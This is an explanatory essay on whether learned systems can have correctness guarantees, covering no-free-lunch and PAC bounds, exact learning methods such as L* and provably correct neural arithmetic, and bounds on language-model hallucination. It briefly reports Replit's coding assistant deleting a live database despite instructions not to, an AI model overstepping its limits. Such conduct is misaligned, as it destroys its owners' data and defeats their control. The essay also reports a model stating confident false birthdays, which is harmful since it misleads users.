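# Can systems that learn from examples carry hard correctness guarantees?

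## What a correctness guarantee is, and the claim that learning rules it out

In machine learning, a computer infers a rule from examples, whereas in traditional software a programmer writes the rule down. To build a program that recognises skin cancer in photographs, engineers collect photographs that doctors have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match most of the labels. The engineers then run the model on photographs that no doctor has labelled. For some traditional programs, mathematicians can prove that the written steps give the right answer on every input the program accepts.

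A correctness guarantee, in the strict sense, is a proved statement that a named object has a named property on a named set of inputs, under stated assumptions and at a stated confidence. If the statement holds for every input in the set, not just on average, it is a worst-case guarantee. Many people who build or study learned systems think such systems can never have one, because a system that generalises from examples must sometimes be wrong. Whether they are right matters a great deal for AI agents, which book flights, change databases or steer cars without a person approving each step.

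### The claim and its most formal version

In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) wrote that for systems based on statistical learning "perfect accuracy is intrinsically hard to achieve". Ad targeting and fraud detection didn't need perfection, since any improvement on the previous system was useful. But consumers expect software to work every time, and an AI travel agent that booked the right destination on only nine trips out of ten would fail commercially. They doubted that the techniques behind 90% accuracy would reach 100%, and called it an open question whether anyone can build a deterministic system out of parts whose behaviour varies by chance.

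Two years later, their Princeton group measured the gap in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy had risen a lot and reliability only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. This is evidence about the models companies have built so far and does not show what learning can or cannot achieve.

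Others go further than "hard". O'Reilly's *The machine learning paradox* makes a popular argument that a curve passing through every data point has merely memorised the points, so a useful model must miss some of its training data and will therefore miss some new data too. In the passage that Big Medium reproduced, accuracy may reach 99% "but never 100%". Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, treat it as an established finding that nobody can fully prevent wrong outputs from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots.

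The most ambitious version comes from a philosopher. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, gives every AI mechanism M two scores. Its certainty is

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)],

where f(x) is the mechanism's answer to input x, Spec(x) is the correct answer, and "sup" (supremum) picks out the input with the highest probability of error. This is a harsh measure. A mechanism that reliably fails on one input in a trillion scores zero. Its scope is

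S(M) = K(I) + K(O),

where I and O are the sets of possible inputs and outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given object. Floridi conjectures that for some constant k between 0 and 1, the same for all systems, every "sufficiently expressive" mechanism obeys C(M) · S(M) ≤ k. A calculator for single-digit sums could then be certain because its scope is tiny. GPT-4 could not, and no amount of training or engineering would change that.

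Floridi does not prove the inequality. He points to the no-free-lunch theorem (a result on what no learning algorithm can do across all tasks), to known limits on verifying software, and to two philosophers of science. Karl Popper held that finite observation never conclusively verifies a universal statement, and W. V. O. Quine held that the data always fit more than one theory. Floridi invites readers to prove or refute the inequality, and says he would bet that it is an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

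By December 2025, *No Universal Hyperbola* (Immediato, 2025) had refuted the inequality for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the prefix-free version, where no valid program is the opening of another, every program has at least one bit, so every mechanism has a scope of at least 2. But the inequality requires any mechanism with certainty of one half or more to have a scope of at most 2k, which is below 2, so even the calculator violates it. For the plain version, Immediato constructs a counterexample in which the output set takes arbitrarily many bits to describe and the mechanism is identical to its specification, which can be anything. The mechanism's certainty is then 1, and its scope can be arbitrarily large. A larger k would fix the problem with the calculator but would not rule out this counterexample.

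Immediato's counterexample refutes the formula but not the intuition behind it, because the example is correct by stipulation and did not have to be learned from data. Kolmogorov complexity was also a poor measure of scope, because it does not track breadth. A few lines of code can print every possible text of up to a million characters, so that enormous set has very low complexity, while a set of a hundred long random numbers has much higher complexity. In *Epistemic Trade-Off*, Immediato (2025) also objects that no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so engineers and regulators cannot check where any real system falls on this measure.

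In stating the conjecture, Floridi also conflates being right on every input with being able to prove it, a mistake that is common elsewhere. He describes C(M) as the tightest *provable* bound on error, but nothing in the formula requires a proof.

### Three readings

"Learning rules out guaranteed correctness" can mean any of these:

- **A.** No learner succeeds on every possible target. (The target function is the correct input-output rule that the learner is trying to recover.)
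- **B.** Every learned model errs somewhere.
- **C.** Nobody can know from examples alone that a learned model does not err.

People often confuse these claims, and much of the argument that learning rules out guarantees depends on that confusion. B does not follow from A, because a learner that fails on some targets may still succeed on the one it actually faces. A single learned model without errors would refute B but not C, because its owners might have no way of finding out that it had none. C is also limited to what can be done "from examples alone", and an engineer who reads the numbers inside the model or checks its answers by some independent method is using more than examples.

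Floridi's appeal to no-free-lunch supports A, his inequality expresses B, and his appeal to Popper belongs with C. In the University of Waterloo's *Measuring AI's ability to learn is difficult*, a computer scientist says of today's successful tools that "nobody can provide guarantees that they will continue to be successful", which is close to C. But C concerns a model that already exists, while the study behind that remark, by Ben-David and colleagues, concerns whether a task can be learned at all. It showed that no mathematical method can always determine this for one broad family of learning tasks.

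The nine cases that follow test all three readings, starting with purely statistical assurance and ending with machine-checked proof.

### Bob's algebra question

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student, Bob, who is stuck on an algebra problem. He asks a language model, which answers 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks. Should he believe its answer?

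It depends first on where the 90% came from. Suppose the developers took a large bank of solved problems, fitted the model to some of them (the training data), and held others back as test data so that the model could not score well by memorising. If they drew each problem from the bank at random, separately from the rest, the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. A weaker condition often suffices, called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. If the developers shuffle a fixed stack of a thousand problems and deal them out, the draws are exchangeable but not independent, since a problem already dealt cannot come up again.

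Under the i.i.d. assumption, a test score supports a promise about future performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this promise as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. Such data comes from the same source as the training data, and that source yields each kind of input with the same probability as before. Bob's problem may come from a different source. Perhaps his teacher likes long word problems and the bank held only equations. A difference between the source of the training data and the source of the inputs the model receives in use is called distribution shift, and the contract does not cover it.

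Even if Bob's problem did come from the bank, the 90% is an average. A model could earn it by getting every problem with fractions wrong and every other problem right. If Bob's problem has fractions, that model will get it wrong despite its score. Theorists of algorithms also distinguish average performance from worst-case performance. Roughgarden (2020) explains in *Distributional Analysis* that average-case analysis judges an algorithm against a specific probability distribution over inputs, which risks tailoring the algorithm too closely to that distribution, whereas worst-case analysis assumes no distribution.

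A worst-case guarantee for the whole bank would cover Bob's problem, and would still cover it if the teacher changed the mix. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains why, using a small model with 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible input sequences. The proofs split the inputs into groups and bound the model's performance on each group separately. These bounds can be combined into a bound for any mixture of valid inputs, so the guarantee holds when the mixture changes, but it does not cover inputs from outside the set.

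### Three kinds of "irreducible" error

Arguments for the claim often lean on the idea that some error is irreducible. The word covers three different situations.

The most familiar source of error is label noise, where the input does not fully determine the answer. *Imprecise Oracles Impose Limits to Predictability in Supervised Learning (Extended Abstract)* finds that people choosing between risky prospects disagree with their own earlier choices on the same problem. No rule that sees only the problem can match labels that change from one occasion to the next. The lowest error rate that any rule could reach on such data is called the Bayes error. It is a property of the task, and it is zero for a task like algebra, where the question determines the answer. The O'Reilly argument about curves relies on the unstated assumption that the data are noisy. If the data points lie exactly on a straight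 line, and the learner's hypothesis class (the set of rules it can choose from) contains only straight lines, then a perfect match to the examples is no sign of memorising.

What counts as noise depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that what one model treats as random can be structure in a richer model that tracks more hidden variables. Kirchhof and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute about the error left after fitting a straight line to curved data. Some call this error irreducible because no amount of data will shrink it as long as the model is a straight line, while others call it reducible because a better class of models would remove it.

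A learner can also go wrong because it has seen too few examples. This error is not irreducible, since more examples from the same source reduce it, though some may remain at any finite sample size. For example, the error bar on an average rate narrows as more events are counted, although each single event stays just as random.

The case that threatens hard guarantees is the remaining one, where the examples fit several rules that disagree on inputs the examples never reach. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a minimal construction with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Every training example is at input 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit that is fixed in advance and has no effect at input 0. Even after a billion training examples, the learner has only even odds of predicting the label at input 1 correctly. Its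 error there isn't noise, because someone who knew the hidden bit would never make it. More examples from input 0 can't remove the error, but a single example from input 1 would.

Real training sets usually include some examples from the neglected region, and Young calculates how much they reduce the uncertainty. If a fraction η of the examples come from input 1, the uncertainty does fall eventually, but it barely changes until the number of examples n approaches 1/η. For a situation that makes up a millionth of the data, the learner needs something like a million examples before the uncertainty falls much.

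The problem also occurs outside toy constructions. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records several times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness. The held-out score gave no grounds for choosing one model over another, though the models would have behaved differently in use. Refuting reading C requires a way to choose between such models that doesn't rely on more examples from the same source.

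### Five questions for any guarantee

Much of the confusion about guarantees comes from leaving part of the statement blank. Five questions fill it in:

1. Which object has the guarantee: the learning procedure, the trained model, a single output or the whole system?
2. Which property does the object have?
3. On which inputs?
4. Under which assumptions?
5. With what confidence?

Suppose Bob's 90% came from a thousand test problems. The object is the trained model, and the property is that it agrees with the answer key nine times in ten. The inputs are future problems from the same bank, taken on average, and the assumption is that problems are drawn i.i.d. The confidence is about 95% that the true rate is within two percentage points of the score. This is a sound statement about the model's average accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether a particular answer, such as 42, is correct.

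Whether a guarantee is possible can depend on what it covers. A guarantee for a learning procedure shows that the procedure tends to produce good models, which is weaker than certifying a particular model. Amit and colleagues apply the guarantee to each output. The model must prove its answer correct to a separate, hand-written checking program, which rejects wrong answers with high probability on every input. The guarantee for the model itself is still only average-case. A whole system can also be reliable when it contains an unreliable model. Floridi himself recommends designs of this sort, such as a car with a formally verified braking controller and a learned vision system. Immediato objects that the conjecture covers only the machine and omits the human oversight and surroundings that affect its reliability in practice.

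The property need not be full correctness either. Rabanser and colleagues recall the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live company database despite instructions not to. The database's owners could have tolerated some bad code if they had a guarantee that the assistant could not delete the database. A narrow prohibition like this is also far easier than "write good code" to turn into a specification, the formal statement of what a system must do or avoid. But the proof is only as good as that specification and its other assumptions, such as that the sensors work or that next year's inputs resemble this year's.

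The confidence a system needs depends on who catches its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Small error rates add up when nobody is checking. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes a hundred-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. For comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration's target for aircraft is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

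## Learning to compare two numbers from examples

A programmer can compare two numbers correctly in one line of code. The task is also a clean test of whether a learner can find an exact rule from examples alone, because the labels contain no noise and anyone can check an answer. The input is a string of d bits (zeros and ones), where d is even. Each half of the string is a number in binary, so 1001 holds 10 and 01, which are 2 and 1. The learner receives some strings, each labeled "yes" or "no", and has to find the rule behind the labels. The rule could be that the left number is greater than the right one, or that it is greater than or equal to it. These two rules give different answers only when the numbers are equal.

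### No free lunch on four inputs

With d = 2 there are just four inputs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose a learner has seen that 10 gets "yes" and 01 gets "no". It has not seen the two ties, 00 and 11, and there are four ways to fill in their labels. Each of the four happens to match a simple rule:

| Correct rule | Label of 00 | Label of 11 | Mistakes if the learner answers "yes" to both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
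| left ≥ right | yes | yes | 0 |
| left > right | no | no | 2 |
| the left bit is 1 | no | yes | 1 |
| the right bit is 0 | yes | no | 1 |

A learner that answers "yes" to both ties makes four mistakes in eight answers. Any other pair of answers also leads to four mistakes. For each unseen input, half of the completions have "yes" and half have "no", so either answer is wrong in half of them. This argument holds for any learner and any number of inputs, as long as some inputs are missing from the examples.

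This is the simplest form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. He took it to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Suppose one scientist keeps whichever method does best on held-out data, and another keeps whichever does worst. Wolpert argued again in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that without assumptions about the target, nobody has grounds to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis to the second's.

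The textbook version, in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), doesn't average over targets. For any learning algorithm for yes/no questions, and any number of examples m that is less than half the number of inputs, there is a source of examples, labelled by a consistent rule, on which the algorithm's error rate exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof.

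The proof scales up the four-input table to 2m equally likely inputs and every possible way to label them. A sample of m examples misses at least half of these inputs, and on each missed input the learner is wrong in half of the labellings. Its error rate, averaged over labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected error is at least 1/4 on some labelling. An error rate can't be more than 1, so to average 1/4 it must exceed 1/8 at least a seventh of the time.

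All of this assumes that the target is completely unrestricted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that averaging uniformly over all targets amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is still equally likely to be either value however many examples have been seen. They see no reason to accept Wolpert's assumption. They do accept a weaker result, that no algorithm working from data alone does well in every situation where some other algorithm would. But many standard algorithms take a hypothesis class as input along with the data, and can fairly be expected to do as well as possible relative to that class.

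Goldblum and colleagues based their 2023 reply on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, which Floridi used to measure scope. Labels drawn at random almost never have a short description. If the labels in real problems do, a learner that favours short descriptions can beat guessing, and Goldblum and colleagues used this to derive error bounds that carry over from one domain to another. Their reply depends on real labels having short descriptions, which could in principle stop being true, whereas a stated hypothesis class is at least an assumption that an engineer can write down and defend.

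If the target can label the four inputs in any way, the label of 00 gives no information about the label of 11. Assuming that the target is either "greater than" or "greater than or equal" lets a learner infer the label of every other tie from one labelled tie.

### What 284,000 random examples buy

Given a hypothesis class, random examples can support a guarantee that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the learned rule has a small error rate on further inputs from the same source. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard form of this guarantee in 1984, and it later became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

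For a finite class H the proof takes a few lines. Assume that H contains the target and that the learner returns some rule in H that fits all n examples. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits n independent ones with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad rules, and the chance that any of them survives the whole sample is therefore at most |H|e^(−εn). This drops to δ or less once

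n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set a slightly stronger version of the guarantee as an exercise. Each example may come from a different source, as long as the draws are independent, and the guarantee then applies to the average of those sources.

Linear rules can compare two numbers, and they form a class of manageable size. A linear rule gives each bit a weight, adds up the weights of the bits that are 1, and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. For four bits, two per number, the weights 2, 1, −2 and −1 make the total equal to the left number minus the right. A threshold of 0 gives "greater than or equal", and a threshold of 1 gives "greater than". A classical count of the ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points shows that there are at most 2^(d²) different linear rules on d bits, which is at most 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ for 64 bits.

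The natural logarithm of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ is about 2,839. For an error rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence, n is (2,839 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 284,000 examples, a tiny fraction of the 2⁶⁴ (roughly 18 billion billion) possible inputs. Cutting the chance of a bad result from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only about 1,600 more examples, but halving the error rate doubles the sample.

This guarantee applies to the learning procedure and holds before any data arrive, whereas a held-out test bounds the error of one finished model. It covers every linear target and every source of inputs, as long as the source does not change. It is not a worst-case guarantee. If the inputs are uniformly random, an error rate of 1% still allows 180 million billion wrong answers, and the bound does not identify which inputs produce them.

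### Two billion examples and still no answer

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, used the comparison of two numbers to show how far a low error rate can be from no errors at all. They require exact learning, in which a learner succeeds only if its rule is correct on every possible input. This is the same as requiring a low error rate under every distribution of inputs, because if the rule gets any input wrong, some distribution puts all its weight on that input.

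If every string of d bits is equally likely, the two halves tie with probability 2^(−d/2). With four bits, the ties are 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111, a quarter of all strings. With 64 bits, a tie comes up about once in 4.3 billion draws.

Their Theorem 3.2 uses such rarity to derive a lower bound on the number of examples needed to learn any hypothesis class. The bound depends on p, the smallest probability with which two different rules in the class disagree on a random input. For every learner given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, the class contains a rule that the learner fails to identify with probability at least 1/4.

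The proof considers a sample that contains no input on which the two rules disagree. Both rules give such a sample the same labels, so the learner returns the same answer under either rule, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. The probability that n examples include no input on which the rules disagree is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − np. When n is no more than 1/(2p), this is at least 1/2. The learner's probabilities of failing on the two rules therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

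For the two comparison rules on 64 bits, 1/(2p) is 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion. With fewer examples than that, no learner can reliably tell "greater than" from "greater than or equal". A sample of 284,000 has only about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing a tie. The situation is the same as in Young's construction with the hidden bit, except that nothing is deliberately hidden here. The inputs are uniformly random, every string can occur, both rules are linear, and the labels split almost evenly between "yes" and "no".

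A larger class can require more examples. Suppose it also contains the rule that always answers "no" and the rule that answers "yes" only to the string of 64 zeros. Both are linear, and they disagree on a single input. By the same theorem, a learner needs about 9 billion billion random examples, half the number of possible inputs, to tell them apart reliably.

Exactness is possible despite the bound if the target is known to be one of the two comparison rules, because a single tie then shows which one it is. After about 20 billion random examples, there is a 99% chance that the learner has seen a tie, and once it has, its rule is correct on every input.

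On random strings, a learner that confuses the two rules would be wrong only once in 4.3 billion times, but inputs in use are rarely random. A purchasing agent with a limit of $500 will meet plenty of prices of exactly $500, because people like round numbers. If it learned from random pairs, it would have an almost perfect test score but no basis for deciding this case, which is the one its owner is likely to ask about.

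### Choosing the examples

In the same paper, however, György and colleagues prove that every linear rule on d bits has a "teaching set" of at most 2d + 2 labelled examples from which a maximum-margin learner recovers the rule exactly. For 64 bits, that is at most 130 examples, compared with more than two billion random ones.

A maximum-margin learner picks the flat boundary that separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples and stays farthest from the nearest example on either side. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can be drawn as the corners of a square. If the target is "the first digit is greater than or equal to the second", only 01 gets "no". When the learner is trained on 00, 01 and 11, it picks the boundary parallel to the diagonal from 00 to 11, halfway between that diagonal and the corner 01. The unseen corner 10 correctly falls on the "yes" side. If the learner had been trained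 on only 00 and 01, it would have split the square halfway between those two corners and got 11 wrong.

In higher dimensions, the inputs at the edges of the gap determine the boundary. Carathéodory's theorem in geometry implies that d + 1 pairs of these inputs, one from each side, are enough to fix it, which gives the 2d + 2.

But a teacher has to choose these examples. When György and colleagues drew examples at random from the inputs at the edges of the gap, the number the learner needed grew exponentially with the length of the string. The right set depends on the target rule, so the teacher must already know it. The set also depends on the learner, and György and colleagues expect an ordinary multilayer neural network to do very poorly with the same 130 examples. In their simulations, even the simple linear learner took extremely long to reach the exact rule when they trained it by gradient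 descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used to train nearly all neural networks.

### Asking questions: Angluin's L*

A learner can ask for examples instead of relying on a teacher to pick good ones. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied several kinds of questions a learner might ask a teacher, two of which became standard. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and the teacher gives its correct label. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, an input on which the rule is wrong.

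In the comparison problem, one question of either kind replaces billions of random examples. A learner that knows the target is one of the two rules can ask for the label of 64 zeros, or propose "greater than" and see whether the teacher objects.

Angluin's best-known algorithm, L*, learns finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. The set of strings it accepts is a regular language. The Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present L* as an exact learning procedure for the whole class of regular languages.

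L* relies on the fact that two strings must lead to different states if adding some ending to both produces one string that is accepted and one that is rejected. For example, suppose the target is the set of all strings of the letter a whose length is a multiple of three, including the empty string.

1. The learner asks about the empty string (yes) and about a (no). The answers differ, so it needs at least two states.
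2. It asks about aa (no). So far aa looks just like a. The learner proposes a two-state machine that starts in an accepting state and moves at the first a into a rejecting state, where it stays.
3. This machine accepts only the empty string. The teacher returns the counterexample aaa.
4. The learner adds aaa to its table and asks about aaaa (no). Now a and aa no longer look alike, because one more a turns the first into a rejected string and the second into an accepted one. The learner adds a column for "followed by one more a", which takes one further question, about aaaaa (no).

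| String | Accepted? | Accepted after one more a? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (empty) | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |
| aaa | yes | no |
| aaaa | no | no |

The table has three different rows, so the learner proposes a machine with three states in a loop, and the teacher confirms it. The learner has used five membership queries and two equivalence queries to find a machine that is right on infinitely many strings. In general, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the counterexamples.

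Without equivalence queries, the learner could never be sure its machine is correct, because infinitely many regular languages agree with any finite list of answers. The guarantee therefore depends on those queries being answered correctly. When the target exists as a formal specification, a verifier can compare the proposed machine with it and supply counterexamples. Often there is no such specification. According to Fisman, in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*, L* has many applications in the design and verification of systems, where the target may be a device that engineers can run but whose internals they can't inspect.

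An engineer who knows a limit on the size of such a device can replace the teacher with a finite test. Two different automata with j and k states always disagree on some string of length at most j + k − 2. If the device has no more than ten states, testing the three-state machine above on all strings of up to 11 letters is conclusive, and there are only twelve such strings, counting the empty one. A larger alphabet requires far more strings, but the test is still conclusive.

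An engineer without a size limit can use random tests instead. Such tests can meet Valiant's PAC criterion, which Angluin compared with equivalence queries. If a proposed machine agrees with the device on about 460 random strings, then with 99% confidence its error rate is below 1% on strings from the same source. But this doesn't guarantee that the machine is exactly right, and the tests could easily miss a rare failure. A human expert who looks for counterexamples may do better than random tests, but failing to find one doesn't prove the machine correct.

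### Learners without a preference

Theorem 3.2 guarantees only that a learner fails on at least one of two rules. A learner that returns "greater than or equal" whatever the data therefore succeeds when that is the target, though it is useless for anything else. György and colleagues close this loophole for learners that have no such built-in preference.

A learner is symmetric if changing the training data in a certain way changes the learned rule in the same way. For example, if every "yes" and "no" in the data is swapped, a learner with label symmetry returns the same rule with "yes" and "no" swapped. If the bit positions are shuffled, a learner with variable symmetry returns the same rule with its positions shuffled in the same way. Multilayer networks trained by gradient descent usually have both properties, at least on average over their random starting weights.

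Exchanging the two halves of the string turns "left ≥ right" into "right ≥ left", and then swapping "yes" and "no" gives "left > right". On uniformly random strings, a symmetric learner is therefore exactly as likely to fail on "left ≥ right" as on "left > right". So the bound of 2.1 billion examples applies to "left ≥ right" alone, with a chance of failure of at least 1/4.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, keep track of positions, so they lack variable symmetry. But at the start of training they treat the symbols 0 and 1 alike. Swapping every 0 and 1 reverses the order of the two numbers, and György and colleagues find that a similar bound applies.

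From this they argue that research on reasoning should aim for exactness rather than good average performance. They blame statistical training for language models' documented errors in simple deduction. Some of that evidence is now dated, since it came from models up to early 2025, and they conceded that training on more and more benchmarks might remove the embarrassing errors without any change of method. The theorems, by contrast, hold for any learner with the stated symmetry, however large, but only when it learns from random pairs of inputs and answers.

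Changing what the learner sees can help a lot. György and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer on small logic puzzles to decide whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. They also trained it on the same puzzles with each step of the deduction written out. It did far better with the steps than without them, but was still not exact. With the steps, it solved essentially all of 2,048 test puzzles from the generator that had made its training data, and 99.9% of puzzles from a different generator.

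### Networks that provably learn arithmetic

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, proved that neural networks trained by gradient descent can be exact. Their networks learn binary addition, binary multiplication, the rearrangement of bits, and an instruction called "subtract and branch if negative", which in effect compares two numbers. A computer with only this instruction can run any program.

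The network trains on single steps of addition rather than whole sums. Schoolbook addition repeats a few local rules, such as "1 plus 1 leaves 0 and carries 1", so each training example covers one small block of bits and leaves the rest blank. For two 10-bit numbers, 40 examples are enough to cover all 1,048,576 possible sums. To add, the network takes the current state of the calculation as input and outputs the next state, which becomes its next input, for up to 20 rounds.

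The proof concerns networks with two layers and infinitely many units, for which theorists can calculate the effect of training. For each output bit, training examples that match the current state push the output toward the right answer, and some that don't match push weakly against it. The matching examples outweigh the others as long as fewer than four push the wrong way, and at most one ever does. Random starting weights add noise to each network, so the method trains many networks separately, averages their outputs and rounds to 0 or 1. With enough networks, the probability that the rounded answers are right on every input and at every step can be made as close to 1 as desired. The number of networks needed grows roughly with the square of the number of bits.

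So the guarantee covers every sum of the chosen length, and its confidence refers to the random starting weights. However, the researchers have to build the examples by hand so that they don't interfere with one another, which makes this another teaching set. Longer numbers also require training again. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) extends the method to networks that work on graphs, which are points joined by links. Its proofs still assume infinite width and generally a limit on the number of links per point.

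*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) removed the limit on length. Its learner is a small network that moves around an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step, the network reads one square, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring square. Its memory is a list of numbers h. Each symbol x has its own matrix A[x], and reading x changes h to A[x]h. Other matrices score the possible symbols to write and moves to make, and the network picks the option with the highest score.

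The training data are recordings of a hand-written expert program. They contain what the expert read, wrote and did at every step, but not its internal state. Recording each step matters because E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that no algorithm can identify every computable function from input-output pairs alone, even with unlimited examples. A theorem by Papazov and Flammarion shows that step-by-step recordings remove this barrier.

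The networks learned from 25 recordings of binary additions with at most three digits, and could then add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried. One such sum takes about 50 million steps, and every step was right. Another network, with 4,335 adjustable numbers, learned from 75 recordings to act as a universal computer, which reads a program from the grid and runs it. It also ran five programs that were not in its training.

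None of that is proof. The researchers constructed a faulty adder with 14 internal states, against the expert's 11, that matches the expert on every sum of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so no amount of data on short sums could expose it. The finite test for automata also has no counterpart for machines on an unlimited grid. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take two such machines and calculate how long the test inputs must get for testing to be conclusive.

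The researchers therefore examined how a trained network works internally. They ran it on random inputs, recorded the values of its memory, and grouped nearby values into discrete states until each combination of state and symbol led to exactly one next state. This was simpler for a variant of the network whose matrices hold probabilities, because the researchers could take the most probable option. The result is an ordinary finite controller, small enough to reason about. The researchers then matched its states to the phases of the expert's procedure and showed by induction that the two never diverge. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers verified them, and a program checked the finite part, the individual transitions. The eight proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, as well as the universal computer, for inputs of any length.

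The guarantee is weaker for the trained network itself. The network matches the extracted controller on all inputs only if its memory stays close enough to the discrete states, however long the calculation runs. Papazov and colleagues found that this held in their tests, but they did not prove it. Getting the full guarantee requires running the extracted controller instead of the network.

### Readings A and B

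Reading A, that no learner succeeds on every possible target, is a theorem if the targets include every way of labelling the inputs and the learner sees too few of those inputs. Hirata's proof establishes this. But the theorem does not apply to a learner whose targets come from a known class. L*, for example, learns every regular language if its teacher answers correctly.

Reading B, that every learned model errs somewhere, is false. The extracted adder is correct for numbers of any length, although it is arguably not a learned model, because gradient descent produced the network and the controller is a separate object that was proved correct afterwards. L* is a clearer counterexample because the teacher confirms the same machine that the algorithm learned. In both cases, however, somebody could already state the correct rule, either to answer the learner's questions or to prove the result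 equal to it.

An agent that has to compare a price with a limit can do it with one line of ordinary code. György and colleagues accept that when the input is already in symbols, learning can safely be confined to speeding up the search for answers. They want exact learning for tasks that arrive in ordinary language, where a learned system must first translate the words into symbols. One 2025 system they cite translated mathematical statements correctly 76% of the time on problems like those in its training, and 46% of the time on others.

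## Language models and facts seen only once

A learner that has found the rule for comparing two numbers can compare numbers it has never seen. Birthdays follow no rule, so someone who has memorised a million of them still has only about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing the next person's. Language models learn from text that is full of facts like birthdays, and for these facts theorists have proved a strong version of the claim that a system that generalises must make mistakes.

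In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Kalai. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

### Estimating what the data left out

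Suppose ten sentences in a collection of text state someone's birthday. Six give Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next such sentence is about someone new is the share of sentences whose fact appears exactly once, here 20%. Alan Turing devised the estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see why it works, suppose we remove one of the ten sentences at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It is new to the other nine only if its fact appeared once, and the chance of that is two in ten. The estimate works for any source of independent examples, and with n examples its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

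Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned the estimate into a lower bound on hallucination. They assumed ideal conditions, in which the world never changes and the training documents are i.i.d., contain only truths, and state at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that the training data don't help distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods.

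If 20% of the training examples state a fact that appears once, then about 20% of future text from the same source will state facts that the training data lack. A model that imitates the source will also make unseen statements about 20% of the time. It has no way to tell which of them are true, and false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its unseen statements will be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, with probability at least 99%,

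hallucination rate ≥ s − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large.

The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many other facts the model has never seen. The model may have memorised every fact that appears once, so these are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

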